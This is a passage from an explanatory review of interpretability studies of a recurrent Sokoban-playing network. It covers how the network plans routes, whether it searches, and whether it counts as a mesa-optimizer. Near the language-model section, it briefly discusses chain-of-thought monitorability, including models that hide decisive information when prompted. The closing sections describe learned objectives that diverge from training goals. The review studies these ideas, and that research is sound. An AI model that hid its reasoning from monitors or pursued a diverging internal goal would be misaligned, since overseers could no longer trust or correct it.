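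The researchers also tried 2 to 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. In most collections, 2 to 4 steps helped a little and more steps added nothing. The exception was XSokoban, where the agent solved level 29 only with 128 thinking steps, which amount to 1,161 layer updates before the first move.

This single success at one setting could easily be luck, because the agent failed hundreds of levels and the researchers tried seven amounts of thinking time on them. It is also possible that a very long computation finally found the solution. Another level is slightly better evidence that longer computation can help, because the agent solved it with 32 thinking steps and also with more. On the level mentioned earlier, the agent instead succeeded with less thinking time and failed with more.

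### How far a route can reach

Human-made levels differ in many ways at once, so they don't show why larger boards are harder. The researchers therefore designed a pattern that they could enlarge to any size. The agent has to push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right, through a zigzagging series of vertical lanes. It solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares, with five lanes, and failed all the larger ones. On those, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

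Similarly, the agent solves a 20 by 20 version of the level used earlier to study backtracking, but not the 30 by 30 or 40 by 40 versions.

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations in the path channels weaken as a route gets longer, until too little is left to extend it. On the 40-by-40 board, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares even after 50 moves, or 150 ticks, so the network was not short of time. In training, boxes and targets were never very far apart, so the weights only had to be strong enough for those distances.

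To see how quickly a route can fade, suppose each new square receives 0.8 times the activation of the square before it. This number is only an illustration. If a change to the weights raised it by a factor of 1.2, to 0.96, the route would reach much further:

| Squares from the start | Activation at 0.8 per square | Activation at 0.96 per square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
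| 30 | 0.001 | 0.29 |

A factor of 1.4 would raise it to 1.12. The activation would then grow from square to square until the network's $\tanh$ functions limited it. Any stray activation that should have died out would grow in the same way.

The researchers tried this on the real network by multiplying the weights that carry the ConvLSTM layers' outputs to the next update, but not the weights from the encoder. With a factor of 1.2 and no retraining, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the backtracking level up to 40 by 40. On much larger levels, the routes faded again.

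The factor in the successful runs was almost certainly 1.2, although one passage in the paper gives 1.4. The appendix gives 1.2 for both kinds of level and shows that, with 1.4 on the 40-by-40 board, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations on other squares changed rapidly and randomly at every step. Scaling all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well than the method used in the successful runs.

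This experiment is good evidence that the network learned a general way of extending routes. If it had memorized routes that fit on a 10-by-10 board, strengthening its weights would not have produced correct routes on a board sixteen times as large. The network could already extend a route around unfamiliar walls, and only the strength of the signal limited the route's length.

But the limit also distinguishes the network from a conventional search algorithm. A\* may run out of time or memory on a large level, but its stored routes don't fade as they get longer. The network's range depends on weights tuned to the training boards, and only a narrow range of weights keeps routes from dying out without letting activity grow out of control. It would be useful to know whether the network with stronger weights solves more of the human-made levels, and whether it still plays ordinary levels as well.

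### Boards that break the rules

Bush and colleagues kept the boards small and changed what was on them. They reasoned that if the network looks for routes between boxes and targets, it should do so on any board that has both. So they tested it on the boards described earlier that had no agent, and it still planned routes even though nothing could push the boxes.

They also added boxes and targets. In three published examples with five boxes and two with six, the decoded routes again connect boxes to targets. This helps explain why agents trained with four boxes can play with seven. If the same local rules extend every route, an extra box mostly adds one more route that grows alongside the others.

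The network also found a detour whenever the researchers blocked a planned route with a new wall. Some detours were long. In one level, a box that could have gone straight down to its target had to go right, down, left and then up.

The network was less reliable when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, and the timing may explain why. The plan changed in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Five examples are far too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers read the plans from different layers. But the results fit Bush and colleagues' suggestion that the network stops working on a route once it is complete. The winner-takes-all mechanism in FAR.AI's network could have the same effect, because a direction that has already won suppresses new alternatives.

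### Two boxes and one target

The agent can also fail for reasons other than distance. Taufeeque and colleagues found an ordinary 10-by-10 level, from the medium training set, in which it tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box onto the target, removes it, puts the other box there, and repeats this indefinitely. The agent gains nothing from this, because the penalty for removing a box cancels the reward for placing one, and every step adds a further penalty.

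Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a problem from 1973 that exposed a weakness in early planning programs. Block C is on top of block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Some programs treated "A on B" and "B on C" as separate tasks and finished one before starting the other:

- If the program starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again to put B on C.
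- If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A. It then has to take both blocks off to reach A.

The solution is to interleave the tasks by moving C to the table, putting B on C and then putting A on B.

In the Sokoban level, too, the agent completes one task by undoing another. But both of Sussman's goals can be met at once if the program acts in the right order, while two boxes can never share a target. The agent's main mistake is therefore its choice of target, and reordering its pushes would not help unless one of the boxes went somewhere else.

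The failure fits the gap noted earlier in the weight analysis, because competition between directions on a square does not necessarily resolve a conflict between two boxes' routes to one target. The network also plans largely from the current positions of the boxes, so the agent may form the same plan again each time the boxes return to those positions. Many search programs avoid such loops by keeping a list of positions they have already examined.

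Taufeeque and colleagues rarely saw this failure. The network usually handles boxes that depend on each other, as in Bush and colleagues' examples, where the plan redirects one of two boxes headed for the same target. But it does not resolve every such conflict, even on a board of the size it trained on.

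## Comparisons: other networks, another game and language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from DRC(3,3) playing Sokoban. Both later groups also ran some of their tests on other networks, and the Cambridge-led group probed an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. These experiments are smaller than the main ones, but they help separate findings that depend on DRC(3,3) from those that depend on Sokoban.

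### The same layers in other arrangements

DRC(1,1), DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) use the same ConvLSTM layers as DRC(3,3) but stack and repeat them differently. The ResNets have no recurrent layers. The last column of the table gives the rise in the share of medium levels solved, with six thinking steps for DRC(3,3) and five for DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1):

| Network | Layer updates per move | Probe finds box routes | Edits steer the agent | Gain from thinking steps |
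|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | Yes | Yes | 4.7 points |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | Mostly the next few pushes | Not reported | Similar to DRC(3,3) |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | Yes | Yes | 0.8 points |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | Yes, in layers 6 to 8 | Yes | 5.3 points |
| ResNets | No recurrent layers | Yes | Yes, in the one tested | Not possible |

DRC(1,1) is the smallest network, with a single layer that runs once per move. With six thinking steps, it makes only seven layer updates before its first move, fewer than DRC(3,3) makes with none. Taufeeque and colleagues still found much the same behaviour in it. Its plans grew longer and more accurate during thinking steps. On levels it solved only with thinking steps, it put the first three boxes on their targets later than it did without them, as DRC(3,3) does.

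DRC(1,1) also paces. Thinking time removed just over 60% of its early cycles, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3), and the researchers infer that more of its cycles are accidental. But DRC(1,1) gets only a ninth as many layer updates per thinking step as DRC(3,3), so its plan may be less complete when it starts to move. Giving it 54 thinking steps would match the number of updates and show whether the remaining cycles disappear.

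The box-direction probe's F1 score was 72.3% for DRC(1,1), compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3). A figure caption in the same paper gives 60% and 84%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The DRC(1,1) probe predicts the next few pushes well and distant ones much less reliably. We would expect this if a route grows by one square per layer update. DRC(1,1) could then add only one square per move to each piece of a route, and it would have to start pushing while its routes were still short.

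Bush and colleagues chose two networks that make nine updates per move, like DRC(3,3). DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each. Both trained for 100 million steps, compared with 250 million for the group's main agent.

DRC(1,9), which has only one layer, solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Small probes could decode the routes of the boxes and the agent from that layer. Editing those routes steered the agent in the shortcut levels, though edits to the agent's route worked more reliably than edits to a box's route. A single layer is therefore enough to hold a plan that affects behaviour.

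Five thinking steps, or 45 extra ticks, helped DRC(1,9) solve only 0.8% more medium levels. On 1,000 levels, the number in the group's main test, that would be eight levels, which could easily be chance. The F1 score of its decoded plan did rise over those ticks, so a higher score doesn't guarantee better play. The score can also rise when the network settles on a route that fails.

DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained much more from thinking steps. It never repeats a layer within a move, so planning does not require repeated ticks. Probes found box routes reliably only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's path only in layers 8 and 9, which suggests that the network plans the boxes' routes before the agent's path.

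DRC(9,1) needs more moves than the other two networks to form a plan. One possible reason is that only three of its layers hold box routes, and each runs once per move. A route could then grow by about three squares per move, compared with up to nine in DRC(3,3).

Edits to box routes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest the network represents its box plans in several layers but changes them only at layer 6. Someone choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone would have underestimated how much these plans matter. The edits also had to be four times as strong as the probe's vectors, which makes it more likely that some of their effect came from disrupting the network.

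In 2019, Guez and colleagues tried different recurrent units. A simpler gated unit, with no separate cell state, played nearly as well with half as many parameters, while a unit without gates was unstable in training. They didn't look for plans inside these variants, but the simpler gated unit's performance fits FAR.AI's later finding that its network lost only about a fifth of its solve rate when the researchers removed the information in the cell state.

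### Planning without memory

A ResNet chooses each move from the current board alone. FAR.AI's ResNet has nine blocks of convolutional layers and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as FAR.AI's DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on the activations of all the blocks together and got an F1 score of 84.5%, almost the same as for DRC(3,3). The probe predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead, compared with at least 90% for DRC(3,3).

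The ResNet builds its plan layer by layer. When the researchers probed the layers separately, the score rose through the first four and reached 63.9%. A probe that combined the layers scored much higher, so they suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan. But the combined probe also had 1,024 inputs for each square, so it could more easily combine weak clues into a forecast.

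The ResNet recomputes its plan from scratch at every move, so the plan doesn't improve as the agent makes more moves. Thinking steps can't help, since the same board always produces the same activations. Pacing wouldn't help either, and if the agent always took its highest-rated move, returning to an earlier position would make it repeat the same moves until time ran out. The lack of purposeful pacing therefore follows from the ResNet's design and is not an experimental finding.

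The comparison separates having a plan from refining it over time. DRC(3,3) can keep an unfinished route and continue working on it after the next move, and both pacing and the gain from thinking time depend on this. The ResNet can't do so, yet its activations predict pushes about as well. Guez and colleagues count better play with more time as one of three signs of planning. A ResNet can't show that sign, however good its plans are, so passing the test can support the claim that a network plans, but failing it is little evidence that a network without memory doesn't.

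Taufeeque and colleagues write in their introduction that the ResNet's plan is causal, but the appendix gives only probe results. Bush and colleagues did edit a ResNet's plans, but in a different network with 24 blocks. Their probes for box routes became more accurate until about layer 10, and those for the agent's path until about layer 16. DRC(9,1) follows the same order, with boxes first and the agent's steps later. In two of four published examples, the network had a successful plan by layer 10. In one of these, the plan first led two boxes to the same target and then rerouted the box that had another option.

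Edits at the first layer very successfully steered both the agent's route and the box's in this ResNet. This is surprising because the probes are more accurate at later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan in the first layer and refines it afterwards, so an early change affects the refined plan.

A simpler possible explanation is that the first layer's "never" vector means little more than "wall". First-layer activations at a square depend on only a small patch of the board, which is rarely enough to determine a route but is enough to identify a wall, and the right answer for a wall is always "never". Under this explanation, adding the vector to the squares of the short route would have the same effect as blocking them, and the later layers would find the detour even if the first layer contained no plan. Repeating the edits without the "never" vectors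 would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Boxworld, Pac-Man and Atari

Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(3,3) on other games. In Boxworld, the agent collects coloured keys and uses each one once to open a box of the same colour, which may contain another key. Opening the wrong box can leave the agent without a key it needs later. After 200 million steps, DRC(3,3) solved about 80% of levels, compared with about 50% for the best ResNet. Several methods eventually solved nearly all levels. When trained on few levels, DRC(3,3) again overfitted less than DRC(1,1).

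In MiniPacman, DRC(3,3) learned faster than the ResNets and scored higher. In Gridworld, a set of mazes that suited VIN, it also did much better than a plain convolutional network, which solved 90%. The team also tested it on five Atari games that seemed to involve planning. DRC(3,3) set records on three and was competitive on the other two, but it clearly beat flat LSTMs on only two of the five, *Asteroids* and *Up'n Down*.

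These results show that networks with this design learn many games well. They are not evidence that the networks plan in those games, because the team tested extra thinking time only in Sokoban and did not examine the networks' activations. The thinking-time test would be hard to interpret in MiniPacman, where the ghosts keep moving while the agent waits. Boxworld would suit it better, since nothing there changes until the agent acts.

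Bush and colleagues later trained and probed a DRC(3,3) on their own version of the game, which they call Mini PacMan. The mazes are random and measure 13 by 13 squares. The agent earns 1 point for food, 2 for a power pill and 5 for eating a ghost, which it can do for 20 turns after taking a pill. The rest of the time, the ghosts chase the agent using A\*.

The researchers first probed for the direction from which the agent will next enter each square, as they had in Sokoban, but had little success. After trying other concepts, they got better results by limiting the forecast to the next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe could then decode whether the agent would visit a square, but decoding the direction well required a 3×3 probe. The decoded squares tend to form connected paths, often towards a pill or a ghost that the agent can eat. Compared with the plans in Sokoban, larger parts of these paths change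 during play, and the network seems to consider several paths at once.

Bush and colleagues call the results very preliminary. They report no edits, so we don't know whether the agent follows these paths. They also chose the 16-step limit only after their first concept had failed.

An agent without a plan might also produce much of this pattern. The squares nearest to the agent are usually the ones it is most likely to visit within 16 steps. If the network stored only each square's distance from the agent and the location of the nearest food, a probe could still make fairly good predictions. The baseline probes can't rule this out, because they receive the contents of at most nine squares and usually don't have the agent's position. A probe that receives each square's distance from the agent would be a better control.

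Still, a shorter and less stable plan would make sense in Mini PacMan, because ghosts can make a route useless within a few steps. In Sokoban, only the agent changes the board, so a route can stay valid until the end of the level.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach to driving policies, where other moving agents matter even more. It probes for both the car's own plans and the network's predictions about surrounding vehicles. The method it shares with the Sokoban studies is no reason to expect path channels in a driving policy.

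### Why Sokoban suits this network

Bush and colleagues point out that a grid-shaped hidden state is particularly well suited to a game played on a grid with local rules. The path channels and extension kernels depend on this match, because a push moves a box only to the next square. In a game where pieces jump across the board, a 3-by-3 kernel could not represent such a move in one update.

The small number of actions also helps. The network has several channels for each of the four directions, but its 96 channels would be too few to do this for hundreds of actions.

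Sokoban is also deterministic. A push from a given position always has the same result, so one arrow per square is usually enough. If a push sometimes failed, a good plan would need a next step for each outcome, and the known mechanisms have no obvious way to store such alternatives. Because the whole board is visible, the network doesn't have to remember which moves it has made or guess what is behind a wall.

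These features make this way of planning easy to learn, though planning in general requires none of them. They also make it easy to find, because researchers know which activations to compare with which square.

Bush and colleagues think their method could work on other agents and sketch how to apply it to *Breakout*, a game in which a bouncing ball removes bricks from a wall. Researchers could probe for the bricks that the agent will remove with its next ten hits, watch whether a planned tunnel through the wall forms, and then edit the plan to move the tunnel. For a simulated robot whose network has no spatial layout, they would have to probe a whole layer at once. The paper leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. It also cites a study that found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

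### The step to language models

Language models lack most of these features. They choose each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Their activations have a position for each token already in the text but none for the tokens still to come, whereas the Sokoban network has a position for every square a box might reach. Language models therefore can't have path channels and extension kernels in the same form. Researchers can still use the same methods, training probes to predict what a model will write later and editing the activations to see whether the text changes.

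*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the Sokoban findings into separate claims, which are useful for comparison with other studies. These include the claims that the network's activations predict several steps ahead, and that the network refines its plan over successive stages of computation, revises a blocked or inferior route, and extends several partial plans in parallel. The recent language-model studies discussed here mostly concern prediction several steps ahead.

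That kind of prediction seems to depend on the task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested linear probes trained to predict tokens further ahead as language models continued ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

Randomness can't explain why a linear probe failed to read the continuation from the language models' activations. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the text so far fully determined what came next. FAR.AI's probe, in contrast, predicted box moves 50 steps ahead. The distances aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense. One bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, whereas most sentences can continue in many acceptable ways, so a language model has little need to settle a word eight tokens early.

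*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studies language models trained specifically to solve planning problems. Most of the models produced nearly optimal plans for new problems of the same kind. Linear probes could predict from the models' activations whether an action was valid, and they scored best from the middle layers onwards. This resembles the part of a transition model that FAR.AI found, which keeps impossible moves out of a route. But a model could represent which actions are allowed without representing which ones it will take later, so this result alone isn't evidence of a stored plan.

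Even a probe combined with a successful edit may not be enough to show planning. In one experiment, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) probed models for the animal they would name in the next sentence. It then replaced the last token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, to see whether the models would name that animal instead. The paper considers planning unlikely here because the model doesn't have to prepare a context in which the animal will fit. The model could carry information about the animal forward and use it only when it reaches the word.

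The Sokoban evidence meets this stricter condition because, in the levels with a plugged corridor, the agent's planned path to the far box changes its first step. FAR.AI's two tests for a causally represented plan, prediction and editing, don't explicitly require such an effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare their analysis of the weights with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They note that the explanations in that paper rely on the measured effects of interventions and each apply to only one prompt, whereas the Sokoban network's kernels are the same on every level. This is an advantage of their approach, but it depends on the network being small, and even in a network this size the function of 21 channels remains unclear.

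Reasoning models, like the Sokoban network, do better when they compute for longer. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revision of its plans to the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. In both cases, training by reward produced a system that revises its first attempt. However, DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning and takes each sentence as input for the next, whereas a thinking step changes only the Sokoban network's hidden state.

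Looped language models are closer to DRC in design because they run the same layers several times before producing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether such models mention the information that decides their answer when a prompt encourages them to hide it. More loops made the written reasoning less revealing on some tasks, but looped models were not substantially less revealing than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The study doesn't look for plans, so the similarity to the Sokoban agent is limited to reusing the same layers.

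A model's written reasoning matters for safety because people can check it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs, though researchers worry that changes in training could undermine this. The Sokoban agent writes nothing, so a monitor would have to read its plan from the hidden state. Researchers could do this because the agent's activations line up with the squares of the board, but a language model's unwritten reasoning has no board to match activations against.

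## Where the evidence conflicts: search, heuristics and mesa-optimization

FAR.AI and the Cambridge-led group agree that DRC(3,3) plans routes for its boxes and acts on those plans. It is less settled whether the network also *searches*, by evaluating several plans and selecting the best, and FAR.AI has changed its answer more than once. FAR.AI also claims that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues an objective by internal optimization.

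### How the verdict changed

Guez and colleagues reasoned that a simple network would struggle to make accurate predictions for the enormous number of positions in a game like chess, whereas a planning algorithm can search from the current position. They therefore took good play on new levels as evidence of planning, but they didn't look inside the network for a search process.

In the first version of FAR.AI's paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues concluded only that training encourages planning capabilities. Taufeeque and colleagues went further in a 2024 forum post, presenting the network as a clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer that researchers could finally study. In a later revision of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" an online search algorithm (one that runs while the agent plays), but that they could not rule out multi-step heuristics.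 In the 2025 revision, they reported with low confidence that the network does not perform explicit search.

The two revisions disagree less than these sentences suggest. Even in the more confident one, the researchers write that their probes give conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of search. Their confidence came from the agent's behaviour. Like a searching program, the agent paces, benefits from thinking time and copes with unusual levels.

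A multi-step heuristic is a rule of thumb that takes several updates to apply, such as the marking of dangerous squares discussed earlier. Taufeeque and colleagues considered a version in which extra ticks help only because each square can gather information from further away. Their evidence against it is that pool-and-inject already carries information across the board quickly, and that the ResNet uses information from a wider area on each move but plays worse. This evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, since pooling discards locations and the ResNet may play worse because it has no memory. FAR.AI's earlier maze network also handles much larger boards, apparently without comparing any plans.

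Bush and colleagues are more inclined to interpret the agent's planning as search. They report that it strongly resembles parallelized bidirectional search, because routes grow from boxes and targets at the same time. They also say the changes of plan shown in their drawings suggest an algorithm that evaluates what it finds.

In the published version of FAR.AI's paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe their findings more cautiously than in an earlier version. The earlier version was titled *Interpreting learned search*, and its subtitle said they had found a value function. The published title mentions neither search nor a value function, and the researchers now describe a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm". The mechanisms are largely the same in both versions, so the change is mostly in terminology.

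### Looking for the value of a plan

A program that compares plans needs a way to score them. DRC(3,3) computes one value, the critic's estimate of future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict it from the hidden state. Probes that read a whole layer explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output, depending on the layer. Probes that read a single square explained between 41.0% and 79.2%.

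The probes' success in the first result is unsurprising. The network computes the critic's value estimate from its last layer, so that layer must contain the necessary information. The estimate is also a single number for the current position, whereas a search needs a number for each plan under consideration. The researchers inspected the single-square probes for the values of different plans and found no such pattern.

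They suspect that the whole-layer probes indirectly count the squares the agent is going to step on. Probes that received only each channel's average over the board, which leaves out where anything is, still explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation. A count would do very well here. If the agent will finish the level in $n$ steps, and we ignore the rewards for individual boxes, the value is roughly

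$$v \approx 10 \times 0.97^n - 0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.97^n}{0.03}.$$

This gives 6.5 points for 10 remaining steps, 3.9 for 20 and 0.6 for 40. The network could therefore estimate its reward quite accurately from the length of a plan it has already chosen, without comparing that plan with another.

The researchers also looked for several plans stored at the same time and found none, but they did see one plan replace another. In one level, the arrows for the fourth box first pointed down and right, then changed to the route the agent took.

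These null results are weaker evidence than a positive result would have been. The box-direction probe gives one answer per square, so its drawings omit any second direction that is active there but slightly weaker. The value probes learned to predict the critic's output, so they could miss a different score that the network uses internally.

### A comparison with A\*

A\* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. It always explores the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. FAR.AI estimated the remaining steps by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. The number of positions A\* explores before it finds a solution is a measure of how much search a level requires.

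If the network searched like A\*, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* expands more positions. The researchers write in the text of the earlier revision that the two numbers do not correlate. In a caption in the 2025 revision, they mention a weak correlation towards the end of the plot and conclude that the network and A\* use different heuristics.

Heuristics may not fully explain the difference. A\* searches over positions of the whole board, and their number multiplies with each box. If four boxes can each stand in five useful places, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A network that extends a route for each box in parallel needs more ticks when the routes are longer, not when there are more combinations. FAR.AI found that levels solved only with more thinking steps do have longer solutions on average. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that the network does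 not search through whole-board positions as A\* does, but weak evidence about whether it searches for a route for each box.

The same difference complicates the comparison with bidirectional search. A conventional program does much less work when it searches from both ends. With three options at every step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ten-step sequences, but two five-step searches cover only 2 × 3⁵ = 486. Bush and colleagues suggest that this efficiency may explain why DRC rivals planners that search only forwards. But a convolutional network updates every square on every tick, whether or not a route passes through it. Growing a route from both ends roughly halves the number of ticks, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold reduction.

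### Rival routes and the strength of an activation

The later analysis of the weights found some of what the probes had missed, namely that the network holds competing partial plans, discards some and keeps one. This is the best evidence that it searches.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations of path channels work like a value function, or more precisely a Q function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected return of each action in each state. The activation for "down" at a square helps decide whether the plan to push down from there is kept. The extension kernels pass activation along the route in both directions, so a wall at the far end can weaken the activation for the first push. Other channels can favour or discourage a route by adding to or subtracting from its activation. The researchers also note that ordinary search programs calculate a plan's value and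 store it as one number, whereas here the activations along a route keep influencing one another until they settle.

A stronger activation should mean a better route if this comparison holds. Early on, it clearly doesn't, because a route growing from a box is already active before it reaches any target. On the level with two equally long routes, "down" won at the box's square by the sixth tick, but the pieces of route kept growing until the eighth, so the network apparently chose a direction before it had finished either route. This level can't show whether better routes win, because both routes were equally good.

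The retreat from walls is more convincing, since the activation there weakens because the route cannot be completed. FAR.AI's probe experiments provide similar evidence. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the plan to send a box where it obviously could never reach a target, the agent didn't push it there. Some part of the network evidently blocks such pushes even when the edited plan calls for them. A stored rule about walls could do this without predicting anything further ahead, but even such a rule would make the agent's choice depend on a consequence of the push.

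Path activations therefore seem to carry information about whether a route is possible. A value function should also reflect how many steps a route takes, and FAR.AI tested this directly.

### Thirteen squares against seven

In ordinary play, the network usually finds the shortest route for a box. To find out why, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both, then removed the shorter one.

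The longer route won because it arrived at the target with a higher activation, which the researchers attribute to the linear extension kernels. When they left three squares missing on the left and two on the right, the one-square head start was enough for the shorter route to win.

The first choice was clearly worse by the training reward. Counting only the pushes, its six extra steps add 0.6 points in penalties and delay the rewards for placing the box and finishing the level. With the discount, the longer route is worth about 2 points less.

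Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network favours whichever valid plan is closest to completion. It normally chooses short routes because all routes grow at a limited speed, so short ones are completed sooner. This fits Bush and colleagues' observation that the network often ignores a new shortcut once it has a complete route.

However, a standard search algorithm could fail the same test, so failing it doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It never compares the lengths of two finished routes, but it returns a shortest one because it finds shorter routes first. If someone tampered with its memory so that a long route and a short route were both two squares from the goal, it might well return the long one.

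The analogy is inexact because the network extends straight routes more strongly than turning ones and suppresses some branches early. But the experiment can still establish that the selection mechanism doesn't measure length, and that the network usually picks short routes because they are completed first. The evidence comes from a single level, with a starting state that is unlikely to occur in play, where the short route would normally have been finished several updates earlier.

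### Which standards the network meets

The groups' definitions of planning and search give different answers when applied to these facts:

| Standard | Met? | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizes, learns from little data, improves with time | Yes | Success rates, though a process without plans might also pass |
| Forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them | Yes, if rejecting blocked routes counts as evaluation | Decoded routes, repairs and edits |
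| Has a causally represented plan | Yes, for box routes | Probes predict pushes, and edits change them |
| Considers several plans and picks the best by predicted outcome | Partly | Routes compete, but their cost is not compared |
| Has the four components of a search algorithm | Partly | Each component has a counterpart, but an incomplete one |

The last standard, from FAR.AI, has four parts: states, a transition model, a heuristic and a value function. The network's states and transition model are incomplete because it plans for each box separately.

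A heuristic determines what a search explores next. A\* uses the estimated total path length, and the chess program Stockfish's heuristics include rules for which moves to try first and which to skip. The Sokoban network's preference for straight lines and the tendency of its routes to grow towards boxes and targets play a similar role. The closest counterpart to the value function is the path activation, with the limits just described.

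Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Two researchers could agree on every mechanism found so far, yet one could call the process a search for routes and the other a multi-step heuristic that builds them. FAR.AI's 2025 verdict includes the word "explicit", and the later discovery of competing fragments doesn't contradict it, because the network has no list of complete plans with a score for each.

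Other disagreements are about facts. The simplest kind of heuristic, which marks dangerous squares but represents no future moves, is no longer a plausible account of the whole network, because the network represents plans that affect its behaviour. But nobody has shown that it compares different orders for moving the boxes, which is the hardest part of many levels. Searching for one box's route is much simpler than searching for a solution to the whole level. To test for the broader search, researchers could take levels where one box's route would block another's and check whether the blocking route's activation falls before any box moves, and which channels cause the fall. They could start with the 21 unlabelled channels.

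### The case for a mesa-optimizer

The term *mesa-optimizer* comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training optimizes a network's weights to increase reward. If the trained network is also an optimizer, its objective may differ from the one used in training. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues summarize this worry as "You don't get what you train for" and compare the situation to evolution.

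Some researchers had already claimed to find mesa-optimizers. For example, one group argued that transformers fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, minimizing its error. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this is hardly the behaviour of an agent. They argue that the Sokoban network shows that *agentic* mesa-optimizers exist, because it acts in an environment and they can identify both its planning process and its learned value function.

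They add that the learned value differs from the training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the path activations do not reflect a plan's length, as the 13-square route showed. They call the difference benign, but it would still be an example of what the theory predicts, a network whose internal objective differs slightly from its training objective.

### Objections

The claimed difference between the two objectives is the weakest part of the argument. In ordinary play the network usually takes short routes, which the reward encourages. It chose the long one only after researchers gave it an artificial starting state. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves locate the preference for short routes in the extension kernels, so it exists in the procedure but not in the quantity they call the value. Inferring a different objective from the value alone would ignore half of the mechanism that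 makes the choice.

It is also unclear whether a path activation is an objective. A route-planning program can score any route it is given, even one it would never propose. In the Sokoban network, the same activation represents the route and determines whether the network keeps it. Strengthening the activation makes the route more likely to be chosen but also changes the plan, so the network has no separate standard for judging the plan. This matters because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The critic is a more conventional value function and seems to take length into account, but it probably evaluates the plan after the network has made it. Neither group has shown that the critic helps choose between routes.

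If an agent optimizes a goal, one would expect it to pursue a different goal when that goal is changed, or to use the same planning process for another task. Both groups changed the network's routes, but not the kind of outcome those routes lead to. FAR.AI's closest attempt used a probe that predicts which target the agent will fill next. The probe's F1 score was 54.3%, and edits made with it worked for 4.6% of the alternatives tried, or at 13.2% of moments if one successful alternative was enough to count. Even a successful edit would only have sent a box to another target. The aim of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into the weights that start and stop routes.

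FAR.AI raised a similar point about its own maze network in the post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The post describes the network as technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers, because its range of goals is so limited. The Sokoban network handles more varied problems, with several boxes and irreversible mistakes, but its range of goals is hardly wider.

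The best answer to these objections is that there is no reason to expect a trained network to store its objective separately. On this view, the activations should be judged by their function. They combine evidence for and against a route, pass it along the route and determine which route survives. When researchers reverse the signal from a wall, the plan changes as the theory predicts. Requiring a separate score for each plan would exclude many learned optimizers only because training built them differently from human-written programs. The network also keeps working towards its usual outcome, since it avoids pushes that obviously ruin a level and often replaces an inferior plan once researchers stop imposing it.

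This is a good defence of calling the network an optimizer of box routes, but a weaker defence of the claim that it has a goal of its own. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say they want to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is, and they describe what they found as only "sort of a value function". Researchers could investigate the network's goal by writing a false target into the channels that mark targets, leaving the picture of the board unchanged, and checking whether the network plans a complete route to the false target. If it did, they would have found a part of the goal that they could change without rewriting the plan.
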